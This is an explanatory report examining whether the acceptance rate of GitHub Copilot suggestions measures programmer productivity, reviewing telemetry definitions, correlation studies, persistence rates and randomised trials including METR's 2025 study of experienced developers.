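# Does the acceptance rate of GitHub Copilot suggestions measure productivity, and what does it miss about novices?

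## What is acceptance rate, and how is it counted?

GitHub Copilot is a programming assistant that suggests code as a person types. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software projects, launched it in 2021. Acceptance rate is the share of Copilot's suggestions that the programmer accepts, and companies that pay for the tool often use it as a sign of how much the tool helps. GitHub advises managers that a rising rate suggests "increasing trust and usefulness". The best-known evidence for that reading comes from GitHub's own staff. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, compared a range of usage measures and found that acceptance rate correlated most closely with how productive users felt. Researchers who study programming education are more cautious. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, cite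 earlier work in which students, especially less prepared ones, struggled to tell good suggestions from bad. A high rate might therefore not mean the same thing for a beginner as for a professional.

The suggestions counted here are inline suggestions. When the programmer pauses, an add-on in the code editor sends the code around the cursor to a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text and code to predict what comes next. The prediction appears at the cursor as dimmed "ghost text", which may finish the current line or fill in a whole block. According to Visual Studio Code's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code*, the programmer can press Tab to accept the text, press Escape to dismiss it, take just the next word or line, or keep typing. In the guide's practice exercise, the reader writes a comment asking for a function that adds up a list of numbers,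 presses Tab to accept the body Copilot supplies, and then runs the function on three lists, one of them empty, to check the answers. The acceptance is logged before this check and stays in the log even if an answer is wrong.

The log itself is sparse. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, used it in a study of 21 programmers and describe its contents. Each entry holds a time, an action, and some features of the suggestion and of the code that prompted it. There are four actions: a suggestion appears, or the programmer accepts it, rejects it, or browses through alternatives to it. Rejection need not be deliberate, since typing anything that differs from the suggestion counts. Someone who reads the ghost text and finds a bug in it therefore leaves the same kind of entry as someone who never looked. From these events comes the formula:

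acceptance rate = suggestions accepted ÷ suggestions shown

Acceptance rate is older than Copilot. *IntelliCode Compose* (2020), a paper on an earlier Microsoft completion system, calls it click-through rate, a term used in web advertising, and reports a value of 10%.

### What the rate might stand for

Acceptance rate is a proxy, a quantity that is easy to measure and stands in for one that is not. It could stand in for several. Perceived productivity is how productive programmers say they are, usually in a survey. Measured productivity is output or time that somebody else records, such as tasks finished or minutes taken. Correctness is whether the code does what it should on all the inputs it will receive. Understanding is whether the person can explain the code, or repair it when it breaks. A student can hand in a correct program quickly and feel good about it, yet be unable to say how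 it works. An employer may tolerate that, at least for a while, but a first programming course is meant to teach students how their code works.

In *The SPACE of Developer Productivity*, Forsgren, Storey and colleagues divide productivity into five dimensions: how content and healthy developers are (satisfaction), what their work achieves (performance), how much they do (activity), how well they work together (communication) and how smoothly the work gets done (efficiency). They recommend measuring at least three of these and including a survey question among the measures. They also warn against ever judging people or teams by activity counts alone, and the number of accepted suggestions appears to be such a count.

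### From opportunity to surviving code

Acceptance is one step in a longer sequence. Ziegler and colleagues published figures for every step, covering four weeks in early 2022 and 2,047 people who were using a free preview of Copilot for their everyday programming. The sequence starts with an opportunity, a moment when the software's rules allow a suggestion (for example, the cursor is not in the middle of a word).

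| Stage | Mean per user | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities | 13,085 | |
| Suggestions shown | 1,872 | 14% of opportunities |
| Suggestions accepted | 504 | 27% of suggestions shown |
| Mostly unchanged after ten minutes | 382 | 76% of suggestions accepted |
| Unchanged after ten minutes | 241 | 48% of suggestions accepted |

The researchers counted a suggestion as "mostly unchanged" if the edit distance between the accepted text and the text later in the file was below 33%. Edit distance counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate the two versions. The last two percentages are persistence rates, the share of accepted suggestions still in the code after a set time.

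The average user accepted 504 suggestions and within ten minutes had altered or deleted 263 of them, 122 of them heavily. After only 30 seconds, 175 of the 263 were no longer intact. These changes don't affect the acceptance rate, which compares only the second and third rows of the table. If a suggestion counted as a success only when it survived ten minutes more or less whole, the rate for the same four weeks would be 20% of suggestions shown. Requiring it to survive untouched would lower the rate to 13%. Neither figure is obviously the right one, because a programmer may want a rough draft to edit, so editing a suggestion doesn't prove it was useless.

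A minority of heavy users raises these averages. The median user accepted 293 suggestions, and the most active user accepted 5,851. The averages also cover only the 2,047 users who chose to answer a survey, and they accepted slightly more than Copilot users in general.

### How the counting rule moves the number

Defining acceptance rate as suggestions accepted divided by suggestions shown leaves much unspecified, starting with how to combine data from different programmers. Suppose one programmer accepts 300 of 1,000 suggestions and another accepts 6 of 10. Pooling all the suggestions gives 306 of 1,010, or 30%, while averaging the two personal rates gives 45%. The gaps in real data are smaller. The 21 programmers whom Mozannar and colleagues observed saw 1,024 suggestions and accepted 34.0% of them, while the average of their personal rates was 36.5%. In the GitHub data, the pooled rate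 is 27%, the average personal rate 26% and the median 24%. Differences of this size matter when comparing groups only a few points apart, and a few heavy users can determine a pooled rate. Both kinds of average also hide the variation between programmers, which among the 21 ranged from 14.3% to 60.7%.

Whether acceptance is counted by suggestion or by line makes a larger difference. In *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo*, Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues (2025) describe a deployment at Zoominfo, a company that sells business-contact data. It began with a two-week trial with 126 engineers in August 2023, followed by a gradual release to more than 400 developers. They found the effect on productivity hard to measure over a short period, so they adopted acceptance rate, on GitHub's recommendation. Over 26 days in late 2024, with some 6,500 suggestions on an average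 day, developers accepted 33% of suggestions but only 20% of suggested lines. These figures imply that an accepted suggestion added about three-fifths as many lines as the average suggestion offered. Developers were either choosing shorter suggestions or accepting only part of longer ones. The suggestion-level rate cannot distinguish these, because it counts a partial acceptance as a full one and treats one line the same as hundreds.

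In Zoominfo's surveys, 90% of the developers who responded said Copilot cut the time their tasks took, with a median saving of 20%, and 63% said they finished more tasks in each planning cycle. These are self-reports, so they measure perceived productivity. The company was also tracking its regular delivery metrics, but put off reporting on them until it could establish that Copilot had caused any change.

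Counting suggestions can also understate how much the longer ones contribute. *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (2024) reports that at Meta, multi-line suggestions made up 16% of the suggestions displayed but 42% of the characters that programmers accepted.

The acceptance rate also depends on what counts as an acceptance. Hutchison and colleagues built their own completion tool, Clover, and gave it to 55 students in an introductory Java course. They excluded suggestions that a student accepted with Tab and immediately edited or deleted, but included slow accepts, in which the student typed out a visible suggestion character by character. On average, each student saw about 73 suggestions. They accepted 17.1 with Tab and left them alone, typed out 1.3, accepted and immediately modified 17.7, accepted and deleted 0.6, and ignored 36.3. By the study's rule, the acceptance rate was about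 25%. If the researchers had counted every Tab press, as ordinary telemetry does, it would have been about 48%.

*Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024), on a tool for writing server-automation scripts, calls the usual acceptance rate misleading because users may delete or rewrite what they accept. It proposes a "Strong Acceptance rate", which counts only acceptances with less than 50% user edits, and reports a rate of 49.1%. That is well above Copilot's 27% under a looser rule, so something other than strictness must explain the difference, perhaps that Lightspeed handles a narrower kind of code.

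GitHub now counts acceptances in more than one way. Its code completion acceptance rate covers inline suggestions. A broader count of acceptances includes clicks in the chat window, such as "apply to file" and the Copy button, but not copying with Ctrl+C. The suggestion-based metrics exclude code written directly into files by coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run code over many steps. This omission has become important because much new code now comes from agents. More than 40% of the pull requests (proposed sets of changes) on GitHub in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

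### Why rates from different tools do not compare

Ranking tools by their published acceptance rates would mean very little, because each rate depends on which suggestions the tool displays and which of those its makers count as "shown". The published rates are 10% for IntelliCode Compose, 22% for Meta's CodeCompose, 27% for Copilot in 2022, and 31% for the completion tool from the editor maker JetBrains. The 22% for CodeCompose, reported in *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023), covers only suggestions that stayed visible for at least 750 milliseconds. Suggestions that disappeared sooner because the developer kept typing are not in the denominator, and including them would presumably lower the rate.

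Acceptance rate depends partly on which suggestions the tool chooses to show. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026), a JetBrains study, reports that only 31% of the completions its model generates are shown, and that users accept 31% of those. Measured against everything generated, acceptance would be about 10%. The team then trained a filter to hide suggestions that the user would probably reject, and tested it on live users of three programming languages, with between 62 and 151 people in each group. Acceptance rate rose by 33% to 48% in relative terms, while the share of all code that came from completions fell by 10% to 14%, a drop small enough to be chance in groups of this size. Users may well have welcomed fewer interruptions, but the tool supplied no more of their code than before. Anyone comparing the two versions by acceptance rate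 alone would have concluded that the suggestions themselves had become much better.

Even Copilot itself varies between editors. In Visual Studio Code, GitHub offers ghost text and "next edit" suggestions, which propose a change elsewhere in the file, but its description of Copilot for JetBrains editors mentions only inline suggestions. The acceptance rate also varies with the work. At Zoominfo it ran from about 14% to 32% depending on the programming language, with web-page markup and database queries towards the lower end. Ziegler and colleagues found that American users accepted 21.2% of Copilot suggestions during weekday working hours and 23.5% at weekends. They caution that their results come from a single system, and that the quality, speed, length and presentation of suggestions could all change how developers respond. Comparing rates over time within one tool is more reliable, provided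 the display rules and the mix of work stay the same.

### Reading a correlation

Research that sets acceptance rate against something else usually reports a correlation coefficient, written r. Take a group of people, each with an acceptance rate x and a second score y, such as an answer to a survey. With x̄ and ȳ for the group averages,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Each person adds a positive amount to the top line if they are above average on both scores or below average on both, and a negative amount if they are above average on one and below on the other. The bottom line rescales the total so that r lies between −1 and 1. If r is 1, all the points lie on a rising straight line. If it is −1, they lie on a falling one, and if it is 0, there is no straight-line relation. A common variant, Spearman's ρ, uses people's ranks instead of their scores, which keeps a few extreme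 users from dominating the result.

Squaring a correlation, r, gives the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line relationship with the other can account for. An r of 0.5 therefore accounts for a quarter of the variation. GitHub's researchers found an r of 0.24 between acceptance rate and felt productivity, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation between users. Such a result can still be statistically secure, because with well over a thousand respondents, chance alone would almost never produce an r of 0.24. A low p-value reflects how rarely chance would produce the result, not how strong the link is. A weak but secure correlation can help track the average of a large group, but it is a poor guide to any one person. Nor does r explain why two scores move together, since a week of easy, repetitive work could raise a programmer's acceptance rate and improve their mood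 without either affecting the other.

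## Does acceptance rate track how productive programmers feel?

The correlation of 0.24 between acceptance rate and felt productivity comes from a survey that Ziegler and colleagues ran in February and March 2022, when Copilot was still a free preview. They emailed 17,420 preview users, selected only for having agreed to receive messages. They could match replies from 2,047 of them, about 12%, to telemetry, the usage events that the editor records automatically.

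On the questionnaire, respondents rated twelve statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One was the general statement "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot." The other eleven covered four of the five SPACE dimensions. They included statements about whether Copilot made respondents less frustrated (satisfaction), whether it improved their code (performance), whether they learned from its suggestions (communication) and whether they finished tasks faster (efficiency). The researchers left out the fifth dimension, activity, because direct measurement generally captures it better than self-reports. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the rest, so the researchers averaged the twelve answers into one score per person.

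Every statement in the questionnaire was about Copilot, so the score measures how much people think Copilot helps them, which is narrower than how productive they feel. A developer having a miserable month could still give Copilot the highest rating. The close agreement among the answers is also a little worrying, since a general liking for the tool could produce it. O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, adapted the questionnaire for researchers who program and found the same close agreement. They caution that nobody has rigorously evaluated whether the scale measures what it is meant to.

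### Three ways of ranking the usage measures

Ziegler and colleagues wanted to know which of their usage measures best matched the survey score, and they approached this in three ways.

They first calculated the correlation (r) between each usage measure and each survey answer, and between each usage measure and the average score. Acceptance rate had the highest correlation with the average score and with at least one statement in each of the four dimensions. Measures of volume correlated much more weakly. The r was 0.11 for the number of suggestions a person accepted over the four weeks and 0.01 for the number shown. It was −0.05 for hours of active use, so heavy users of the editor evidently didn't feel more helped than light users.

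Pairwise correlations are limited here because the measures overlap. Someone who accepts many suggestions per hour usually also accepts many per opportunity, and an ordinary regression containing both can't reliably separate their effects. The researchers therefore used PLS regression (projection on latent structures), which combines overlapping measures into a few composites, each built to vary with the survey score as closely as possible. Acceptance rate had the largest weight in the first composite, to which nearly every measure contributed positively. The second composite separated users who accepted a lot from users who kept what they accepted.

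The two composites explain 43.2% and 13.1% of "the variance", which presumably means variation among the usage measures themselves. These figures can hardly be shares of the variation in felt productivity, because the best single measure explains about 6% of that and adding a second explains little more. Reading 43% as the link between usage and felt productivity would overstate it about sevenfold.

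The last analysis, incremental feature selection, first predicted each person's survey score from acceptance rate alone. The researchers then checked whether any other measure could predict the errors in those predictions, called residuals. Four could, with p-values between 0.036 and 0.047: suggestions shown per hour, suggestions accepted per hour, characters accepted per hour, and the share of opportunities at which Copilot showed a suggestion. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that combining acceptance rate with other measures gives a fuller picture.

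Adding a second measure improves the prediction very little, however. The prediction errors in the paper's appendix imply that acceptance rate alone accounts for 5.9% of the variation in the survey score, and that adding the most useful second measure raises this to about 6.2%. The evidence for any improvement is also weak, because the researchers tested ten candidates, and the four that passed the 0.05 threshold did so narrowly and overlap with each other. The analysis does give some support to acceptance rate as the best single measure. Acceptance rate added information when the researchers started from acceptances per opportunity (p = 0.02), but acceptances per opportunity added nothing significant when they started from acceptance rate (p = 0.48).

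### How strong is a correlation of 0.24?

If acceptance rate accounts for about 6% of the variation in how productive users say they feel, the other 94% comes from other sources, including noise in their answers. The correlation covers 1,780 people, fewer than the 2,047 matched replies, presumably because some people left the statements blank. With a sample of that size, the margin of error puts the correlation between about 0.20 and 0.28, or 4% to 8% of the variation.

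Suppose a manager picks two users at random and guesses that the one with the higher acceptance rate finds Copilot more helpful. With an r of 0.24, the guess would be right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, if both quantities follow roughly bell-shaped distributions. A user whose acceptance rate is one standard deviation above the average, higher than about five in six users, would on average score only 0.13 points above the mean on the five-point scale.

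GitHub described the result more enthusiastically in its announcement, *Research* (2022), as a "strong connection" between usage data and reported benefit. It sorted users into four groups by how useful they said Copilot was and reported a "stark difference" in acceptance rate between the groups. But with an r of 0.24, the acceptance rates of individuals in different groups must overlap a great deal, even if the group averages differ clearly. GitHub also wrote in a heading that using Copilot "correlates with improved developer productivity", but the survey could not establish that because everyone in it used Copilot.

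Still, 6% isn't unusually low for research of this kind. For *Mind the Gap* (2020), Beller, Orgovan and colleagues asked 81 Microsoft developers to rate their own productivity at the end of each working day, and collected 1,479 ratings over five weeks. The time a developer spent in coding software explained 7% of the variation in the ratings, and adding the time spent in every other type of application raised this to only 9%. Beller and colleagues also cite research at Google in which lines of code and seniority together explained 1.7%.

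In *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers at the bank BNY Mellon and found that satisfaction with Copilot was only loosely related to the time developers thought it saved them. Among the 2,754 who answered both questions, the correlation was 0.34, so either answer accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other. Nearly 400 developers were very satisfied but reported saving no more than half an hour a week. If developers' own answers in one survey agree only this well, an automatic log such as acceptance rate could hardly be expected to match their opinions much better. Chen and colleagues had considered using acceptance rates, but could not get them reliably for all engineers.

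The survey answers may also have been too favourable to show a strong correlation. GitHub's *Research*, a later announcement with the same short title, reported that more than 90% of respondents said Copilot helped them finish tasks faster, and 87% said it saved them mental effort on repetitive work. When nearly everyone agrees, the answers vary little, which weakens any correlation with acceptance rate.

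Much of the remaining difference may come from how people use rating scales. Some people habitually give fours and others twos. When Beller and colleagues allowed for each developer's personal baseline, the share of variation they could explain rose from 9% to 34%. They could do this because they had about 18 ratings from each person. Ziegler and colleagues had only one questionnaire per person, so they could not tell a generous rater from a user who benefits more. They also could not check whether the same person feels more helped in weeks when they accept more suggestions, which is closer to what a manager watching a monthly chart wants to know.

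Surveys that ask people about both their usage and their productivity tend to find stronger links between the two. *AI Tools in Software Development* (2026) found a correlation of 0.458 between how often 147 developers said they used AI coding tools and how productive they felt. But in the Copilot telemetry, active hours and the number of suggestions shown were almost unrelated to felt productivity. The studies differ in many ways, and GitHub's sample contained few people who had given up on Copilot. People who like a tool may also overstate how often they use it, a problem the GitHub study avoids by logging usage.

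### Is acceptance a better guide than persistence?

Ziegler and colleagues had reason to expect that persistence would correlate more strongly than acceptance with how productive programmers felt, because a programmer who accepts a wrong suggestion wastes time both reading and removing it. They were surprised to find that acceptance rate had the higher correlation, and this became the study's main finding. How far it holds depends on what the counts are divided by. The table gives the correlation of each count with the average survey score.

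| Suggestions counted | Per suggestion shown | Per opportunity | Per active hour | Per suggestion accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.21 | – |
| Mostly unchanged after 30 seconds | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Mostly unchanged after ten minutes | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Unchanged after 30 seconds | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Unchanged after ten minutes | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

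The right-hand column covers persistence rates as usually defined, and no value there exceeds 0.07. The left-hand column uses the same denominator as acceptance rate. In that column, the value for suggestions that were mostly unchanged after 30 seconds is 0.23, almost the same as for acceptance rate.

The arithmetic explains the difference:

surviving ÷ shown = (accepted ÷ shown) × (surviving ÷ accepted)

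The left-hand column multiplies acceptance rate by persistence rate. For the average user, 86% of accepted suggestions were mostly unchanged after 30 seconds, and most users were fairly close to that (the standard deviation was 8 percentage points). Multiplying by something so nearly constant hardly changes how users rank, so the 0.23 is mostly acceptance rate's own correlation. The strictest persistence rate, the share of accepted suggestions completely unchanged after ten minutes, varies much more, with an average of 46% and a standard deviation of 16 points, yet its correlation with the survey score is zero. So a lack of variation can't be the only reason persistence rates correlate poorly with the score. Multiplying acceptance rate by the strictest rate mostly adds noise, which is why the correlation drops to 0.17.

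The data give good evidence that, among suggestions a user has accepted, the share that survives barely predicts how helpful that user finds Copilot. They give much weaker evidence that acceptance predicts this better than survival does. A company could instead measure the share of shown suggestions that are accepted and still mostly intact after half a minute. This would predict its developers' opinions about as well as acceptance rate does, and it would exclude code that they deleted immediately. GitHub has moved some way in this direction. It now tunes its completion model for characters that users accept and keep, as well as for acceptance rate, according to its article *The road to better completions*.

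Persistence over short periods also correlated more strongly with how productive programmers felt than persistence over long ones. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that accepted code soon becomes part of the program, and that developers no longer connect later changes with Copilot. That seems reasonable, though the shorter measures are also closer to acceptance by construction, as the researchers acknowledge.

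### The template explanation

Ziegler and colleagues argue that whether a suggestion survives matters so little because "coding is not typing." In their view, a flawed suggestion that gives the programmer a structure to work on can be worth more than a correct but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes. They compare using Copilot to a conversation, in which the programmer's edits become part of the request for the next suggestion.

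One of the public comments in their appendix describes such an exchange. A programmer started writing a function to evaluate a polynomial, and Copilot filled in one that worked. The programmer had wanted Horner's method, which uses fewer multiplications, so they deleted the code and began again with "horner" in the function's name. Copilot then supplied Horner's method with one small error. If the programmer had accepted both suggestions, the log would show one deletion and one edit, which would look like a poor result even though the programmer seems to have enjoyed the exchange.

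Some of the correlations fit this explanation. If Copilot's main benefit were the typing it saves, characters accepted per hour should predict how productive programmers feel well, but the correlation was only r = 0.16. For the average length of an accepted suggestion, r was 0.03, too small to distinguish from chance. *AIDev* (2026) similarly reports that many engineers use AI tools more for guidance and exploration than for finished code.

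But the survey did not test this explanation. GitHub's announcement states as a finding that developers "didn't care that much" about having to rework a suggestion, but none of the survey's twelve statements mentions reworking. The researchers inferred the attitude from the near-zero correlations, which could have other causes. A persistence rate doesn't distinguish between repairing a bug, renaming a variable and extending a working function. If repairs annoy people and extensions please them, the two effects could cancel out. Respondents may also have forgotten most of their edits by the time they filled in the questionnaire.

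There is also some evidence that users care about accuracy. In the user reviews analysed in *"My productivity is boosted, but ..." Demystifying Users' Perception on AI Coding Assistants* (2025), accurate suggestions were the most frequently praised feature, with 39 favourable mentions. Reviewers mentioned productivity together with accuracy 13 times, more often than with anything else. They also complained about suggestions that were unhelpful, incomplete or buggy. The numbers are small, and people who write reviews are not typical users, but the reviews are still evidence against the idea that users generally don't mind reworking suggestions. The template explanation probably describes some suggestions well, particularly longer ones, but it remains a hypothesis about why the correlation with persistence is missing.

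In the nearest thing to a replication, O'Brien and colleagues surveyed 868 scientists who program and could calculate a felt-productivity score for 623 of them. They had no telemetry, so they asked how many lines of generated code people typically accepted at once. This was the best single predictor of felt productivity (r = 0.31), explaining 9.6% of the variation. One of the statements used for the score was about producing more lines of code, which could have inflated the correlation, but leaving it out only lowered r to 0.28.

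Different tools may explain why length mattered to the scientists but not to GitHub's users. Most of the scientists used ChatGPT, which can write a whole program in one reply, whereas the average accepted Copilot suggestion in 2022 was about 53 characters long. The scientists were also reporting their own behaviour, which they may have exaggerated.

O'Brien and colleagues offer more than one interpretation. Some respondents described generating a large skeleton of a project and then revising it heavily, which is the template explanation on a bigger scale. But scientists who rarely tested or reviewed their code also tended to feel more productive with AI, which would fit automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it. The survey did not measure code quality, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

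Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) write in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* that surveys generally find that developers who accept more suggestions feel more productive and more satisfied. They cite three studies, two of which are the GitHub survey and the survey of scientists. The positive relationship does seem to recur, but the evidence that it holds for acceptance rate as recorded by the editor still comes largely from GitHub.

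### Language, time of week and habit

Acceptance rate varies with things other than how helpful Copilot is to a given person, such as the programming language. Ziegler and colleagues found higher rates for JavaScript and Python than for TypeScript, a version of JavaScript in which programmers declare what type of data each variable holds. They suggest that these declarations let conventional autocomplete work well, which leaves less for a language model to add. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* reports that developers using Meta's tool also accepted more suggestions in Python (22%) than in TypeScript (19%).

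Some of the correlation may arise because users of certain programming languages both accept more suggestions and feel more helped. The researchers could attribute only 17% of the explained variation to language. Since acceptance rate explains about 6% of the total variation in felt productivity, language accounts for roughly one percentage point. The link looks stronger across languages than across people, with acceptance rates accounting for 38% of the differences between languages in average felt productivity. Averaging over many users removes much of the individual noise, though the comparison included only a few languages.

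American users accepted a larger share of suggestions at weekends, and also on weekday evenings and nights, when the rate was 23%. Perhaps people are more relaxed outside work and accept suggestions more readily. Or those who program at weekends may be different people, or may be working on different things.

The researchers predicted acceptance from three factors: how concentrated a user's activity was on weekdays, whether the suggestion appeared on a weekday, and whether the user usually programmed on that kind of day. The predicted rate was 3.5 percentage points lower for users whose activity was most concentrated on weekdays than for those whose activity was least concentrated. Whether the suggestion appeared on a weekday changed the rate by only 0.4 points, while programming on a usual kind of day raised it by up to 2.1 points. A similar analysis of working hours gave nearly the same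 results, except that the hour itself had no detectable effect.

Someone who normally programs on weekdays therefore accepts fewer suggestions in a rare Saturday session, whereas the relaxation theory predicts they would accept more. The weekend rate is higher mainly because different people are programming. It may also be higher because weekend programmers probably work on more small personal projects, but the telemetry analysis did not identify the type of project.

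More recent data also suggest that acceptance is partly a personal habit. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, analysed 66,329 suggestions from a completion tool at a large technology company. They trained a model to predict whether a developer would accept a suggestion before the tool displayed it. The two most important predictors were the developer's acceptance rate over the previous seven days and the version of the editor, which the researchers treated as a rough indicator of which language model was running.

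These patterns make a company-wide acceptance rate hard to interpret. It can rise because more Python programmers have joined, or because a few people who habitually accept suggestions have become more active, even if nobody's experience of the tool has changed.

### What the study cannot settle

Ziegler and colleagues describe the reliance on correlation as the principal challenge to their work. Their wording is not always so careful. They write in the paper's abstract that acceptance rate "drives" perceived productivity, and they call it the "strongest driver" in a summary on the website of GitHub's research group. Good suggestions could well cause both acceptance and satisfaction. But people who already like Copilot may accept more suggestions because they like it, or easy work may raise both acceptance and satisfaction.

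The researchers give the example of a developer with a faulty Tab key who accidentally accepts 80% of all suggestions. This developer would have a high acceptance rate but would probably be no more productive for it. The researchers argue that acceptance rate is useful only as an indicator of some underlying quality in the suggestions. If people start accepting suggestions for other reasons, the rate no longer indicates that quality, so the researchers warn against using it as the sole criterion.

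The respondents had chosen to join an early preview and then to answer an email that most recipients ignored. People who disliked Copilot had probably stopped using it by then. This selection almost certainly made the average opinion too favourable, but its effect on the correlation is harder to predict. Losing the most dissatisfied users narrows the range of answers, which would tend to weaken the correlation. But if the people who replied were those whose experience had been unusually good or bad, the correlation would be too strong.

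All the data also come from one tool running one model, OpenAI's Codex, a relative of GPT-3 that GitHub has long since replaced. Codex produced short suggestions of uneven quality. Current models are right far more often, and it is an open question whether the same correlation would hold for them.

The authors all worked for GitHub, which sells Copilot and benefits from a simple measure that seems to show its value. But they published their survey scores and usage measurements, so other researchers can check much of the company's summary. Their appendices also include the correlations that weaken the contrast between acceptance and persistence.

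The researchers conclude that acceptance rate can be used for coarse monitoring of a completion system, for example when comparing small changes to the model. But they compared different people using the same system at the same time, not successive versions of the system. People with higher acceptance rates may feel more productive because of their habits or the kind of work they do. If so, an update that raised everyone's rate might not make anyone feel more productive. Testing this would require an experiment that randomly assigned users to different versions, recorded their acceptance rates and asked them all the same questions about how productive they felt.

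## Does acceptance rate track measured output or time saved?

Acceptance rate correlates weakly with how productive programmers feel (r = 0.24). An employer will also want to know whether it tracks how much they get done. That question covers three claims: Copilot helps programmers on average, programmers who accept more suggestions gain more than those who accept fewer, and a change that raises acceptance, such as a new model, also raises output. The first could be true even if the other two were false. If Copilot saved everyone an hour a week regardless of how many suggestions they accepted, acceptance rate would not show who benefits or whether the latest version is an improvement. Most experiments compare programmers who have an AI tool with programmers who don't, so they test only the first claim.

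### Does the tool help on average?

The best-known evidence that Copilot saves time comes from an experiment in May and June 2022. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, recruited 95 professional programmers through the freelancing site Upwork and asked them to write an HTTP server (a program that answers requests for web pages) in JavaScript. They randomly assigned 45 to use Copilot and 50 to work without it, though everyone could search the web. Timing ended when a participant's program passed all twelve tests, which participants could read in advance. The 35 people who finished in each group took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a reduction of 55.8%.

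An effect that large is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0017). But with so few people, the 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) runs from 21% to 89%. The task probably also suited Copilot. Becker, Rush and colleagues point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) that a very basic HTTP server is unlike most software work and probably resembles a lot of the code that language models learn from. They list a smaller effect, 21%, for a randomised trial at Google that gave 96 engineers a single task (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, *How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024).

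Peng and colleagues also asked the participants who used Copilot to estimate how much it raised their productivity on the task. The average answer was 35%, which the researchers call an underestimate. But the control group, who had only watched a one-minute video about Copilot, gave the same average answer when asked how much it would have helped them. The Copilot users had worked more than twice as fast as the control group, but they had apparently learned little from using the tool about how much time it saved them.

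Studies of everyday work usually count output, and they also tend to find gains. Becker and colleagues list a 26% increase for three field experiments by Cui and colleagues. In *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-source Innovation*, Yeverechyahu, Mayya and Oestreicher-Singer (2024) compared open-source packages written in Python with a control group written in R. They estimate that Copilot raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%, from an average of 17 per package per quarter. Becker and colleagues caution that AI may write longer code that does the same job, or lead developers to split one change into several, and either would raise measured output without any more work getting done.

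Programmers can also like Copilot without working detectably faster. In *Expectation vs. Experience*, Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022) had 24 people, all but one of them university students, do one Python task with Copilot and another with IntelliSense, Visual Studio Code's ordinary autocomplete. Nineteen preferred Copilot, and participants rated the helpfulness of its code at 6.16 out of 7, against 4.45 for IntelliSense. Yet the average time was 9 minutes 18 seconds with Copilot and 10 minutes 23 seconds with IntelliSense, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.53). Five people failed to finish within the time limit with Copilot and two with IntelliSense, which could also be chance. In three of the five Copilot failures, wrong code from the tool led to a long debugging session. The average times exclude unfinished attempts, so they may make Copilot look slightly better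 than it was. A study this small could easily miss a moderate time saving, so it doesn't contradict the HTTP server experiment, but it suggests that preference is poor evidence of speed.

In *Dear Diary*, Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft report a similar result from ordinary office conditions. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned engineers at a large software company who had not yet used Copilot either to start using it or to continue without it for three weeks. The final groups had 35 and 29 people. Among those who started, average agreement with "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61 on a five-point scale, and agreement that the tools are useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51. Asked how the tools had changed their work, engineers most often said that they saved time or improved productivity. But the company's telemetry showed no significant change in code written,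 pull requests or time spent coding.

The trial gives good evidence that opinions of Copilot improved, but almost none about whether output did. Butler and colleagues estimated its statistical power for code changes at only 6%, which means it had a 6% chance of detecting a real effect. A quarter of the control group tried AI tools anyway, and a quarter of the treatment group never used them. Many engineers also had little time to code during the three weeks.

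### METR's trials in 2025 and 2026

Becker and colleagues at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a much wider gap between felt and measured speed. In the first half of 2025 they recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, mostly bug fixes and new features that took about two hours each. A simulated coin flip decided whether a developer could use AI on each task. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with a chat window and a coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers logged their own working time, which the researchers could check against screen recordings.

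The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (r = 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), but the developers misjudged how AI affected those times. Some reported that working with AI took less effort, which may have made it feel faster, but Becker and colleagues found the evidence unclear on whether developers were trading speed for ease.

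They also report that developers accepted less than 44% of the AI's output in Cursor. All the developers said they had to modify the AI's code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. The acceptance rate isn't comparable with Copilot's 27%, since the developers worked largely with chat and agents, and it leaves out three developers who had no data. Still, these developers accepted a good part of the AI's output and believed it was saving them time, even though they were slower with it.

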